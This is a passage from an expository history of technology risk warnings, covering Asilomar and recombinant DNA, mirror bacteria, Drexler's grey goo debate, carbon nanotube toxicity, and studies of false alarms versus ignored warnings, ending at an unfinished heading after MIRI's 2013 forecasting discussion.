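During the debate, The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* separated the immediate risk of harm from the more conjectural fear that interfering with evolution would eventually cause unforeseeable disasters. The Falmouth workshop and the mouse experiments addressed only the immediate risk. Perhaps no experiment could settle the fear about evolution, because it was not about a specific organism or kind of harm.

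### Benefits and costs

The guidelines made laboratories safer by forcing newcomers to learn better habits. Many people who entered the field in the 1970s had trained as biochemists and knew little about handling germs. Berg recalled that experienced microbiologists were appalled to see students pouring gallons of bacterial culture down the drain. Church points out that natural pathogens were already more dangerous than any recombinant organism, so the better equipment and training were useful even though the original fear was mistaken.

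The advisory committee also became useful for problems beyond the one it was created for. When its work on laboratory bacteria shrank, it turned to reviewing experiments that put recombinant genes into people. In February 1990 it was considering whether doctors could use such a gene as a marker in cancer patients.

Berg believed that the scientists also gained the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves. That is hard to verify, and there seems to have been little trust in the years right after Asilomar. Activists sued the NIH, and Fredrickson describes about five years of recriminations. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended all research at the two higher containment levels at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board studied the question.

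The board's members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom had known anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the work continue under the NIH rules, with a few additions. This suggests that people outside science could reach a sensible decision when they had time to hear the evidence. It is less clear that they trusted the scientists because of Asilomar.

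Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, credit the debate with preparing the way for clear measures that let people use the technology safely. Pollack is not a neutral judge, because he made the first telephone call to Berg.

The main harm from the restrictions was delay. The moratorium lasted only seven months, but afterwards many researchers had to wait for scarce high-containment laboratories or for approved weakened bacteria. Watson estimated his own delay at a couple of years. Nobody has a good estimate of what medicine lost. Bacterial insulin, the best-known early product, still reached clinical trials in 1980, so its delay was probably not very long.

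Baltimore thought that concern about weapons made with recombinant DNA had done a less obvious kind of harm by drawing attention away from natural pathogens, which he still considered more promising for anyone who wanted to build a weapon. Developers already know what a natural pathogen does to people, but they would have to test an artificial one, which is difficult. Even if he is right, Asilomar deserves little of the blame, because its organisers kept weapons off the agenda.

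### The questions Asilomar excluded

The organisers had left out weapons because they thought scientists had no control over them, and the genetic engineering of people because they claimed no special authority on it. They also paid little attention to what companies might do. Berg and Baltimore later said the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions in which the participants had some expertise.

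Questions about commercial use arose first. The NIH could not force companies to follow its rules, so in January 1980 it set up a procedure for them to register experiments voluntarily. That June, the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that people could patent living things made in a laboratory. The inventor in that case, Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric, had been at Asilomar. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, complained that the conference's participants had considered only experiments they wanted to do and had ignored other uses and misuses.

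The conference's working group on bacteria wrote that military use was perhaps the greatest hazard and called for an international treaty to forbid it. After the conference, Baltimore asked the US arms control agency whether the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbade it. Johnson reports that in June 1982 the NIH's advisory committee decided against adding its own ban because it considered the convention broad enough.

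The Soviet Union had joined the convention too. After the country collapsed, it emerged that Soviet scientists had used recombinant DNA techniques to develop weapons, including microbes that resisted antibiotics and vaccines. At the end of Asilomar, a Soviet delegate had told the participants that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. A sentence in the American guidelines would not have stopped a secret Soviet programme, so Berg was right that the scientists had little control. But the committee was wrong if it thought the convention had dealt with the problem. Church now thinks that deliberate misuse is what the participants should have worried about.

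Human genetic engineering took much longer. In 2018, 43 years after Asilomar, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Detailed rules written in 1975 would have covered techniques that nobody now uses. But people could still have discussed whether parents should choose their children's genes without knowing which enzyme would cut the DNA.

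### Returning to Asilomar in 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. They included lawyers, ethicists and security specialists as well as biologists. The organisers put biological weapons on the agenda, in effect reversing the 1975 decision to leave them out. The agenda also included artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and organisms meant for release into the environment.

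They also gave up on a single statement, and groups of participants instead wrote separate appeals that others could sign. This is some evidence for Baltimore's and Berg's view that a narrow agenda makes agreement easier. The earlier participants had also wanted to restart their own experiments, which gave them a strong reason to reach agreement by Thursday lunchtime.

In a 2015 essay, "CRISPR Democracy", Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study science and society, had objected more fundamentally that scientists at the original conference decided which questions counted as risks and left the public to react afterwards. Adding weapons to the agenda in 2025 only partly answers this, because the organisers still chose the subjects and the guests. But someone has to choose them, and the much wider public discussion the critics wanted would be slow, which would matter if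 the danger were as close as Berg's experiment was in 1971.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, a danger discussed in 2025, seemed much further away. Many molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and DNA, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium.

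In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally infect bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. It could feed on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, such as glycerol. The scientists feared that it might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. They published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article so that others could check the argument.

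The authors thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, whereas Berg had at most about a year between Pollack's call and the step Pollack feared. Some of the authors, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that aim. This was much easier to do before any laboratory or company depended on the cells.

Davis's argument about natural selection offers little reassurance about mirror bacteria. Many combinations of ordinary genes may have arisen in nature, but a living cell cannot become its own mirror image in small steps, so the absence of mirror bacteria in nature does not show that they would fail. Other parts of the case are easier to investigate in advance. The handedness of molecules is established chemistry, and immunologists can test how immune cells respond to mirror-image proteins without making anything that can reproduce.

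Sceptics doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food outside a laboratory, since most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists who issued the warning did not want to prevent that work. The difficult case is a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins. It would make those drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be one of the biggest steps towards a living mirror cell.

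## 1986 to today: grey goo and the nanotechnology that arrived

Unlike mirror bacteria, the replicators that K. Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* (1986) would not be alive. Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hoped that people would one day build with single molecules, much as a factory builds with parts. He feared that a machine able to do this could also copy itself without limit.

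### Drexler's assembler

Chipping flint and etching silicon chips both move enormous numbers of atoms at once, without control over where each one goes. Drexler calls this "bulk technology" in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023), a later edition of the book, and contrasts it with "molecular technology", or nanotechnology, which would handle atoms and molecules individually.

Drexler's basic tool was the assembler, a box, smaller than a living cell, with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his description. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, a tape controls where the arm places them, and a chemical reaction bonds each one to the unfinished product on contact. An arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can swing about fifty million times as often. Drexler assumed only a million placements per second, roughly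 the speed of a fast enzyme.

To copy itself, an assembler would also need a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer. Drexler estimated the total at under 150 million atoms and assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. At a million atoms per second, one copy would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is close to the time a fast-growing bacterium needs to copy itself.

At one copy every 1,000 seconds, a single machine would make 36 copies in ten hours. But if every copy also makes copies, the population doubles 36 times, to 2³⁶, or about 69 billion machines. A machine made of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so all 69 billion would weigh little more than a milligram. The population would weigh a tonne after 66 doublings, in just over 18 hours, and would outweigh the Earth after 138 doublings, in about 38 hours. Drexler noted that the chemicals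 needed to make the copies would run out long before then.

Drexler feared that a simple laboratory accident could release a replicator that did not need special chemicals. Artificial plants with leaves as efficient as solar cells might crowd out real plants, and tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything might spread on the wind and turn the living world to dust within days. The name "grey goo" reflected the idea that such machines could displace life without being better than it in any way people would value.

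Freitas and Merkle trace this concern back to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who expected people to build self-reproducing machines in the following century.

### What the doubling leaves out

The first systematic estimate of how quickly grey goo could consume the biosphere came fourteen years after the book, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). "Ecophagy" is Robert Freitas's word for eating an ecosystem. Freitas worked for Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build assemblers.

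Freitas put the smallest plausible replicator at about 70 million atoms and thought it might copy itself in 100 seconds. Living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in total, and about 23% of that is carbon, so they could supply the material for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines made of diamond-like carbon. Reaching that mass from one machine would take 109 doublings, or about three hours if nothing else slowed replication, and Freitas went on to consider what would slow it.

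One obstacle is distance. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about a month to spread around the world from a single place, but they could cover the planet in 40 minutes if somebody released them at a million evenly spaced sites. So distance would greatly slow a laboratory accident but hardly slow a well-organised attacker.

The machines might also run short of sulphur. The published designs were 4–8% sulphur by weight, while the human body is about 0.2%. A machine that had to collect its sulphur from living things might therefore take up to 41 times longer to copy itself, or about five days instead of three hours. A designer could probably find a way to use less sulphur, though.

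Rock contains plenty of silicon and other useful elements but almost no usable energy. Natural radioactivity in rock supplies at least a hundred billion times less power per cubic metre than the planned nanomachines would need. Machines made of rock would have to run on sunlight at the surface, and Freitas calculated that they would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of life on Earth. Living things are a much better target because they contain both carbon and fuel.

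Waste heat was the tightest limit. Drexler had estimated that ordinary methods of building with carbon would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product. The Earth can shed extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to warm up to radiate more. In Freitas's simplified model, 4 °C of warming lets the planet radiate about 10¹⁶ extra watts. He estimated that the last doubling, which produces half of all the machines, would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. Radiating that heat at 10¹⁶ watts would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months.

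| Average surface temperature | Shortest final doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Shortest final doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 °C of warming in the model) | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100 °C (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Heat would also slow the machines early. If they copied themselves every 100 seconds and the surface stayed below 27 °C, they could double freely only until they weighed 0.001% as much as all living things. The 17 or so further doublings needed to match the weight of all living things would take about seven months.

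Freitas's estimate of 20 months is probably several times too long, because it assumes more heat than the machines could give off. By his own figures, burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat he assumed. With that amount, the machines could finish in about four months for the same warming.

The result depends even more on how efficient the machines are. Drexler thought that with nearly reversible methods, they might in theory give off only 0.1 MJ per kilogram, a thousand times less. The last column of the table shows how little protection heat would then provide. Freitas replied that no existing design came close, and that plants, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon they fix.

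Freitas found that grey goo would slow down and become conspicuous, so people would be safe only if somebody was watching and had a defence ready. This differs in kind from the conclusion of LA-602, in which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that a nuclear reaction in air would die out.

One of Freitas's own scenarios shows how much depends on the defence. He imagined solar-powered dust that builds itself from carbon dioxide and other gases in the air and could block out the sun in about two days. If satellites detected the first 1% of dimming, people would have three and a half hours before darkness. Dust monitors sensitive enough to detect one hundred-millionth of the full amount would give them about 14 hours. Growth would slow after that, because the machines would shade each other, but the planet-wide nets he proposed for catching the dust would need 24 hours for each sweep. They would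 also have to be ready in advance, with 88 kilograms of defensive robots at each of a million sites.

He recommended infrared satellites to look for unexplained hot spots, a long research programme on defences, and an immediate international ban on building artificial life from non-biological materials. The satellites were general-purpose work, since they could also monitor forests and the climate. The defensive nets were an extreme kind of direct work, because neither the machines that would use them nor the machines they would be used against existed. The ban would have disrupted very little research, because nobody was close to doing the experiments.

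The programmer Hal Finney (2000) raised several concerns about the paper in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a reply on an online mailing list, but he also thanked Freitas for bringing "hard numbers" to a debate that had too often consisted of generalities. That assessment is fair. The calculation needed only chemistry and thermodynamics available in 1986, so someone could have done a rough version as soon as the book came out.

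### The public alarm

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. He worried that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that copy themselves, and that small groups could use these technologies without the large facilities that nuclear weapons require. He proposed that people "relinquish" the most dangerous of these technologies, that is, choose not to develop them.

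Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy's essay introduced many campaign groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until the safety questions were addressed. The moratorium would have stopped work on sunscreens and computer chips as well as on assemblers.

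Freitas and Merkle thought that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous, because a ban would not stop everyone and would mostly hold back the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences. Joy had already objected that a defensive shield of nanomachines would be too dangerous to use. Both objections have some force, but neither side had much evidence. Nobody was close enough to building an assembler to be tempted to break a ban, so nobody knew whether one would fail, and nobody could say how a shield would behave.

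Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of tiny machines that escapes from a desert laboratory, brought the idea to many more people. Dyson, who had raised the subject thirty years earlier, wrote a sceptical review, which *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* cites. In spring 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo, but he wrote the following year that he had never used the expression.

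### Could such machines work?

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, thought the fear was groundless because nobody could build an assembler. He had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon and was a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology. He had become interested in the field by reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued about whether assemblers could be built.

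Smalley originally objected that a machine placing one atom precisely would need fingers to control the surrounding atoms too, and there isn't enough room for that many fingers because they are also made of atoms. The atom might also stick to the finger. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers of this kind. He wanted to position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours during the reaction. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they build proteins.

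This answer dealt with Smalley's objection about fingers but left him with a better one. Ribosomes and enzymes work in water, he wrote, and nothing that works in water can make silicon, steel or most of the other materials of modern technology. If the assembler worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He also argued that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. The right one requires many atoms to move in a coordinated way, and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

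Drexler replied that a machine can keep molecules apart until they are in the right position, which prevents most unwanted reactions. Designers would not need every reaction to work, because they could choose the ones that did. He also pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond, and that adding control over position should extend what they can do. He compared the machine to a factory with conveyors and computers, and said that his calculations predicted very low error rates.

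Smalley overstated how much water enzymes need. Chemists had shown in the 1980s that many enzymes keep working in organic solvents with only traces of water. But his point about reliability is harder to answer with calculations. A replicator of Drexler's design might need up to a billion placements. If one in a million went wrong, each copy would contain 1,000 errors on average. Even a 37% chance of a perfect copy would require an error rate of one in a billion. A good design could tolerate some errors, as cells do, but nobody had performed even a short sequence of such placements.

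The New Atlantis (2004) took Drexler's side, writing that no one had sustained a scientific case against his proposal since he detailed it in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). That may be true, but no experiment supported the proposal either. Smalley closed by treating Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work. That was unfair, since people often have sound ideas before they know how to carry them out.

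Smalley also feared that talk of runaway machines would turn the public against nanotechnology, while Drexler feared that false reassurance would leave the United States unprepared for a technology he considered as important as nuclear weapons. They agreed that tiny self-copying machines are possible in water, since living cells are examples. If Smalley was right that they are possible only in water, an artificial replicator would be much like a bacterium and share many of its weaknesses.

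### Factories that stay on the desk

In 2004 Drexler changed his public warning. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", published in the journal *Nanotechnology*, he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that molecular manufacturing does not need machines that can live on their own. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, described the alternative as a bulky desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a printer.

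A factory of this kind could still make the parts for another factory, so production could keep doubling. But its working arms would be fixed in place, and it would depend on an outside supply of purified chemicals, electricity and instructions. An arm that broke off would be a useless speck of dust. To make grey goo, an engineer would have to add the ability to move, find food, digest many kinds of material and carry a full set of instructions. These additions would be difficult to make, and they would make the factory worse at manufacturing.

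This is similar to the biological containment proposed at Asilomar, but it should be more dependable because a desktop factory, unlike the weakened bacteria, would have no ancestor that lived in the wild.

Phoenix and Drexler thought the more serious danger was what people would choose to do with the factories, such as quickly making large numbers of new weapons. They accepted that a runaway replicator is physically possible. Their claim that nobody would have an incentive to build one is convincing for companies but less so for everyone else, since people have written computer viruses just to see them spread.

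The change was more gradual than it looked. Drexler wrote that researchers had begun to abandon the idea of small self-replicating machines more than a decade earlier, and Freitas concluded in 2000 that a machine able to eat the biosphere was very unlikely to arise by accident. Freitas and Merkle reprint a later description in which Drexler's replicators sit in a special chemical bath and stop when it runs out. Specialists had therefore largely dropped the idea before Joy's essay appeared, but the public had not heard about it. Drexler regretted not describing the desktop factory sooner, as well as the name "grey goo", which he thought was too catchy.

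### The study that looked at particles

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of large companies, suspected that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe.

The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, published on 29 July 2004, found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and dealt with grey goo in an annex. Its main concern was a much more ordinary hazard. Companies were already making particles and tubes less than 100 nanometres across, and nobody knew enough about how these would affect the environment or people who breathed them in.

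A very small particle can behave differently from a larger piece of the same material. Cutting a cube into smaller cubes a tenth as wide gives 1,000 cubes with ten times the total surface area, and the surface is where a solid reacts with its surroundings. Tiny particles can also travel deep into the lungs. The working group recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, even if they already allowed the same chemical in larger pieces. It also asked factories and laboratories to treat nanoparticles as hazardous until someone had established whether they were.

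A member of the working group complained in Physics World that hardly a week passed without another scare story or promise of riches. He described the study as a dose of common sense. Corporate Watch thought the study vindicated the groups that had raised concerns. Both could be right, since the campaigners had worried about nanoparticles as well as replicators, and the study supported only the worry about nanoparticles.

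### Long nanotubes and mice

Carbon nanotubes, one of the new materials, are sheets of carbon rolled into tubes a few nanometres to about 100 nanometres wide. They are very strong, and some are thousands of times longer than they are wide. In 1998 a news article in *Science* asked whether they might be the next asbestos, because both come as thin, durable fibres.

The danger of asbestos depends largely on the shape of its fibres. Cells called macrophages normally clear the lungs by swallowing whatever lands there. If a fibre is longer than about 15 or 20 thousandths of a millimetre, a macrophage can't enclose it. The cell keeps trying, leaks damaging chemicals and causes inflammation. Some fibres reach the lining around the lungs, and decades later they can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of that lining.

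In a 2008 paper in *Nature Nanotechnology*, Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues tested the comparison between nanotubes and asbestos. They injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdomens of mice, because the lining there is similar to the one around the lungs and much easier to reach. Some mice received long, straight nanotubes and others short or tangled ones. Comparison groups received long asbestos fibres, short asbestos fibres or ordinary carbon particles.

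The long nanotubes caused inflammation within a day and small scar-like lesions within a week, as the long asbestos did. The short and tangled nanotubes, the short asbestos and the carbon particles had little effect. All the nanotubes were made of carbon, but only the long, straight ones did harm, so their shape was probably the cause.

The experiment lasted a week, much too short to show whether nanotubes cause cancer. It also didn't show whether anyone would breathe in enough long nanotubes for them to reach the lining of the lungs. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one stiff type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but found too little evidence to classify the others. In 2016 Japanese researchers reported that rats that breathed the stiff type for two years developed lung cancer, though not mesothelioma.

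There is still hardly any evidence that nanomaterials have caused disease in people. In 2009 Chinese doctors described seven female workers with severe lung damage, two of whom died, and blamed nanoparticles in paint the women had sprayed. Other scientists pointed out that the workroom had almost no ventilation and that the women had also breathed in other chemicals. If nanotubes act as slowly as asbestos, cancers from exposure in the 2000s might not appear until the 2030s or later, so the lack of cases is only slightly reassuring.

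### Rules and money

The British working group had asked for a dedicated research centre costing £5–6 million a year for ten years, but the government decided against it. In 2007 its science advisers found that over the previous five years it had spent an average of only about £600,000 a year studying the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials.

American spending rose faster. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, reported spending about $38 million on environmental, health and safety research in 2006 and about $100 million in 2012. The share of its budget going to this research rose from roughly 3% to 5%.

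Regulators mostly extended existing rules. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would treat carbon nanotubes as new chemicals, not as a form of graphite. The European Union has required cosmetics companies to label nano-sized ingredients since 2013, and has required chemical companies to provide specific safety data on nanomaterials since 2020. In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended limiting workers' exposure to one microgram of carbon nanotubes per cubic metre of air, averaged over a shift. This recommendation is not legally binding, but it is 3,500 times stricter than the US limit for carbon black, a soot-like powder.

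The Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009) collected reflections on what the British study had achieved. Its contributors included Anthony Seaton, a specialist in lung disease who had served on the working group, and Andrew Maynard, a specialist in airborne particles. Both had also worked on the 2008 mouse study. They already knew a lot about dust and fibres before anybody made nanotubes in quantity, so they knew what to measure.

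### Did grey goo get in the way?

Drexler thought that grey goo had diverted attention from more serious issues, which he listed as research plans for molecular manufacturing and competition between countries. But he did not say that grey goo had delayed the study of nanoparticles, and there is little sign that it did.

Ten years passed between the question in *Science* and the mouse experiment, which needed only mice, a microscope and samples that companies already sold. Lack of money is a better explanation for this delay than the grey goo debate. Governments were spending heavily on developing nanotechnology and very little on checking whether it was safe. The loudest part of the debate fell in the middle of those ten years, which gives some reason to suspect that it delayed the experiment. But toxicologists published the first studies of nanotubes in the lungs of rats and mice in early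 2004, when the debate was near its height. The people who knew how to study fibres were not the people arguing about replicators, so the debate probably took little of their time.

The grey goo debate may have helped a little in Britain. The government commissioned the 2004 study during a public controversy to which grey goo had contributed, and the scientists used it to write about nanoparticles. But the ETC Group was already campaigning about nanoparticles and toxicologists were worried about them, so a similar study might well have appeared a year or two later without any talk of replicators.

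By the middle of the decade, nanoparticle safety was the only policy question in nanotechnology on which a broad consensus was forming, according to The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*. Environmentalists worried about nature, consumer groups about cancer, and companies about the public rejecting their products because of unfounded fears. A frightening story about replicators gave the companies another reason to want credible safety research, though it could also have helped officials dismiss every concern as science fiction.

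The debate probably had little effect on nanoparticle research in either direction. It did more damage to Drexler's own subject, because scientists who wanted funding for new materials had good reason to avoid being associated with assemblers. According to Open Philanthropy (2015), "nanotechnology" now often refers to areas of materials science that have little to do with Drexler's proposal, which is now called "atomically precise manufacturing".

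### Where the assemblers are now

Nobody has built an assembler or a desktop nanofactory as of 2026, but researchers can do some of the simplest steps. In 2003 a Japanese group used the tip of a microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back by mechanical force alone. Other groups place phosphorus atoms in silicon with almost atomic precision to make experimental computer components. In 2025 researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, described a microscope in which specially designed molecules on a surface pull single hydrogen atoms off a silicon probe. These methods are slow, work on only a few kinds of atom, and are very far from a million placements per second.

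Chemists have made more progress with molecules that work in water. They can fold DNA into chosen shapes and design proteins that do not occur in nature. Drexler proposed protein design in 1981 as a first step towards molecular machines. He and Smalley disagreed about whether these methods can lead to machines that build with harder materials, and that question remains unresolved.

Drexler got at least part of the independent review he had asked for. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council examined the idea at the request of Congress. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or range of reactions that such systems would eventually achieve, and it recommended experiments to find out. No large experimental programme followed.

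How strongly forty years without an assembler supports Smalley depends on how hard people tried to build one. Suppose assemblers are possible, as Drexler claimed, but so little effort went into them that there was only a 10% chance of anyone building one by now. The chance of having no assembler today would then be 90% if Drexler is right and 100% if Smalley is right, so the lack of one favours Smalley by a factor of only about 1.1. The same failure would be much stronger evidence if governments had spent billions on the project over those forty years.

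Refuting the idea would take an argument like the one against nitrogen ignition, which put an upper limit on the reaction and showed that it was too slow. Smalley gave reasons to expect difficulty but no such limit. An experimenter could start to measure a limit by making a microscope tip perform 100 different placements in a row. If each has a 99% chance of success, the sequence will work about 37% of the time, and if each has a 90% chance, it will almost never work. The test would be safe because the tip can't copy itself.

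Whether the hazard was real is one of the five tests, and the answer therefore has to remain open for a replicator that somebody builds on purpose. The answer is clearer for the laboratory accident imagined in 1986. Even if assemblers turn out to be possible, a desktop machine designed to use purified chemicals would not start consuming forests, just as a car would not start running on sap.

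## Since 2001: what studies of early warnings found, and how the four cases compare

Four cases are very few to learn from. Since 2001, several groups of researchers have collected larger sets of early warnings, partly to find out how often such warnings prove right. Each group chose its cases by a different rule, and that rule largely determined what it could find.

### Warnings that people ignored

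In 2001 the European Environment Agency, the European Union's environmental information body, published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of histories of fourteen hazards, including radiation, asbestos and CFCs. The editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators did about it and when, what their choices cost or saved, and what people could learn from them.

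The delay between warning and effective action was usually years or decades, and sometimes more than a century. The first clear warning about asbestos dates from 1898. The closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, says that adequate information often existed long before regulators acted on it. Officials sometimes cited a lack of evidence when nobody had looked for any. Scientists identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986, but British researchers didn't start testing whether cows pass it to their calves until 1989. Meanwhile, the government was reassuring people that there was no evidence of such transmission, which the tests eventually found.

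CFCs were different because hardly anyone could have identified the harm before 1974. The editors think people could still have been more careful, because CFCs were artificial, lasted a long time and spread everywhere, so any problem they caused would take many years to go away. Screening new chemicals for these properties is useful because it doesn't require knowing how they might cause harm, though it would presumably also flag many harmless ones.

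The agency chose hazards that had done harm, so all fourteen were real. The editors invited industry representatives to submit cases where governments had taken precautions against a hazard that turned out not to be real, but received no suitable examples. The collection is good evidence of how institutions ignore correct warnings, but it can't show how often warnings are correct.

### Counting false alarms

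The agency tried to fill this gap in a second volume in 2013. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for what they call regulatory false positives. They counted a case only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was absent.

They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 alleged false alarms. They compared each allegation with reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization. The 88 cases break down as follows.

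| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm but nobody regulated | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, and that fear of them is misplaced.

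Their count doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The 88 cases are warnings that someone had called false alarms, not a sample of all warnings, so 4 out of 88 is only the share of those that met a strict definition of a false alarm. The 32 unsettled cases could turn out to be real risks or false alarms. Of the 32 cases classed as either real risks (28) or false alarms (4), one in eight was a false alarm.

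Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also disputes many of the cases labelled real. He was replying to an earlier version of the count, published by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). Cox complains that they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. This is a serious objection, since anyone who does this can label a non-existent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that their sorting was partly subjective but are confident that genuine false alarms are few.

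Hansen and Tickner's definition also excludes some of the best-known false alarms. No regulator acted against ignition of the atmosphere or grey goo, so both would count as unregulated alarms. The fear of an epidemic from the laboratory strain K-12 fits the definition fairly well, because the NIH made its grant holders take precautions that proved unnecessary, but it is not among the 88 cases. Ozone depletion is on the list because a 1994 book had dismissed the danger, though Hansen and Tickner class it as real.

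The swine flu case is the most useful of the four for thinking about timing. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain of flu that resembled the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19. One soldier died. Within two months President Ford had decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Vaccinated people developed a rare nerve disease at least five times as often as everyone else.

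One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this, apparently because its leaders thought distribution would take too long. Storage would have let the government finish the slow work of production early and delay vaccinations, which couldn't be undone. Hansen and Tickner write that more research could not have prevented any of the four false alarms, but that seems too strong in this case, because two small studies, one on human volunteers and one on monkeys, had already suggested that the virus was mild. A few years of experiments did settle the main fears about recombinant DNA.

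### Plans made decades ahead

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to develop an objection to MIRI's work. The objection was that even if advanced AI might arrive later this century, nobody could know so far in advance what to do about it. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013) contains their emails on the subject. They listed about a dozen attempts to look ten or more years ahead and act on the forecast, and Sinick investigated some of them.

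Sinick began with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about population and resources. He knew its reputation as a failed prophecy of doom and noticed that its authors were all about 31 or younger, so he declared the investigation complete. Muehlhauser asked him to check what the book claimed. After reading most of it, Sinick changed his mind. Its main claim was conditional, that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. It also discussed at length whether people could substitute one resource for another, which he had assumed it overlooked.

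In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out how carbon dioxide warms the Earth, and his equation is still in use. But he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he thought the warming would do good. If people had acted on his forecast by burning more coal, they would have made the problem worse.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned from the 1940s that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis worse than the Great Depression. Sinick thought Wiener had overlooked how markets adjust and had hardly changed his views as evidence came in.

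The most encouraging story came from an economist, who said that a policy institute the Ford Foundation set up in India seemed to achieve nothing for ten years, then supplied the people and ideas that helped the country recover from its 1991 financial crisis. If true, this would be an excellent example of general-purpose work proving useful, but Sinick found no other source to confirm it. MIRI drew no confident conclusions from so few cases.

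### Grace's six criteria

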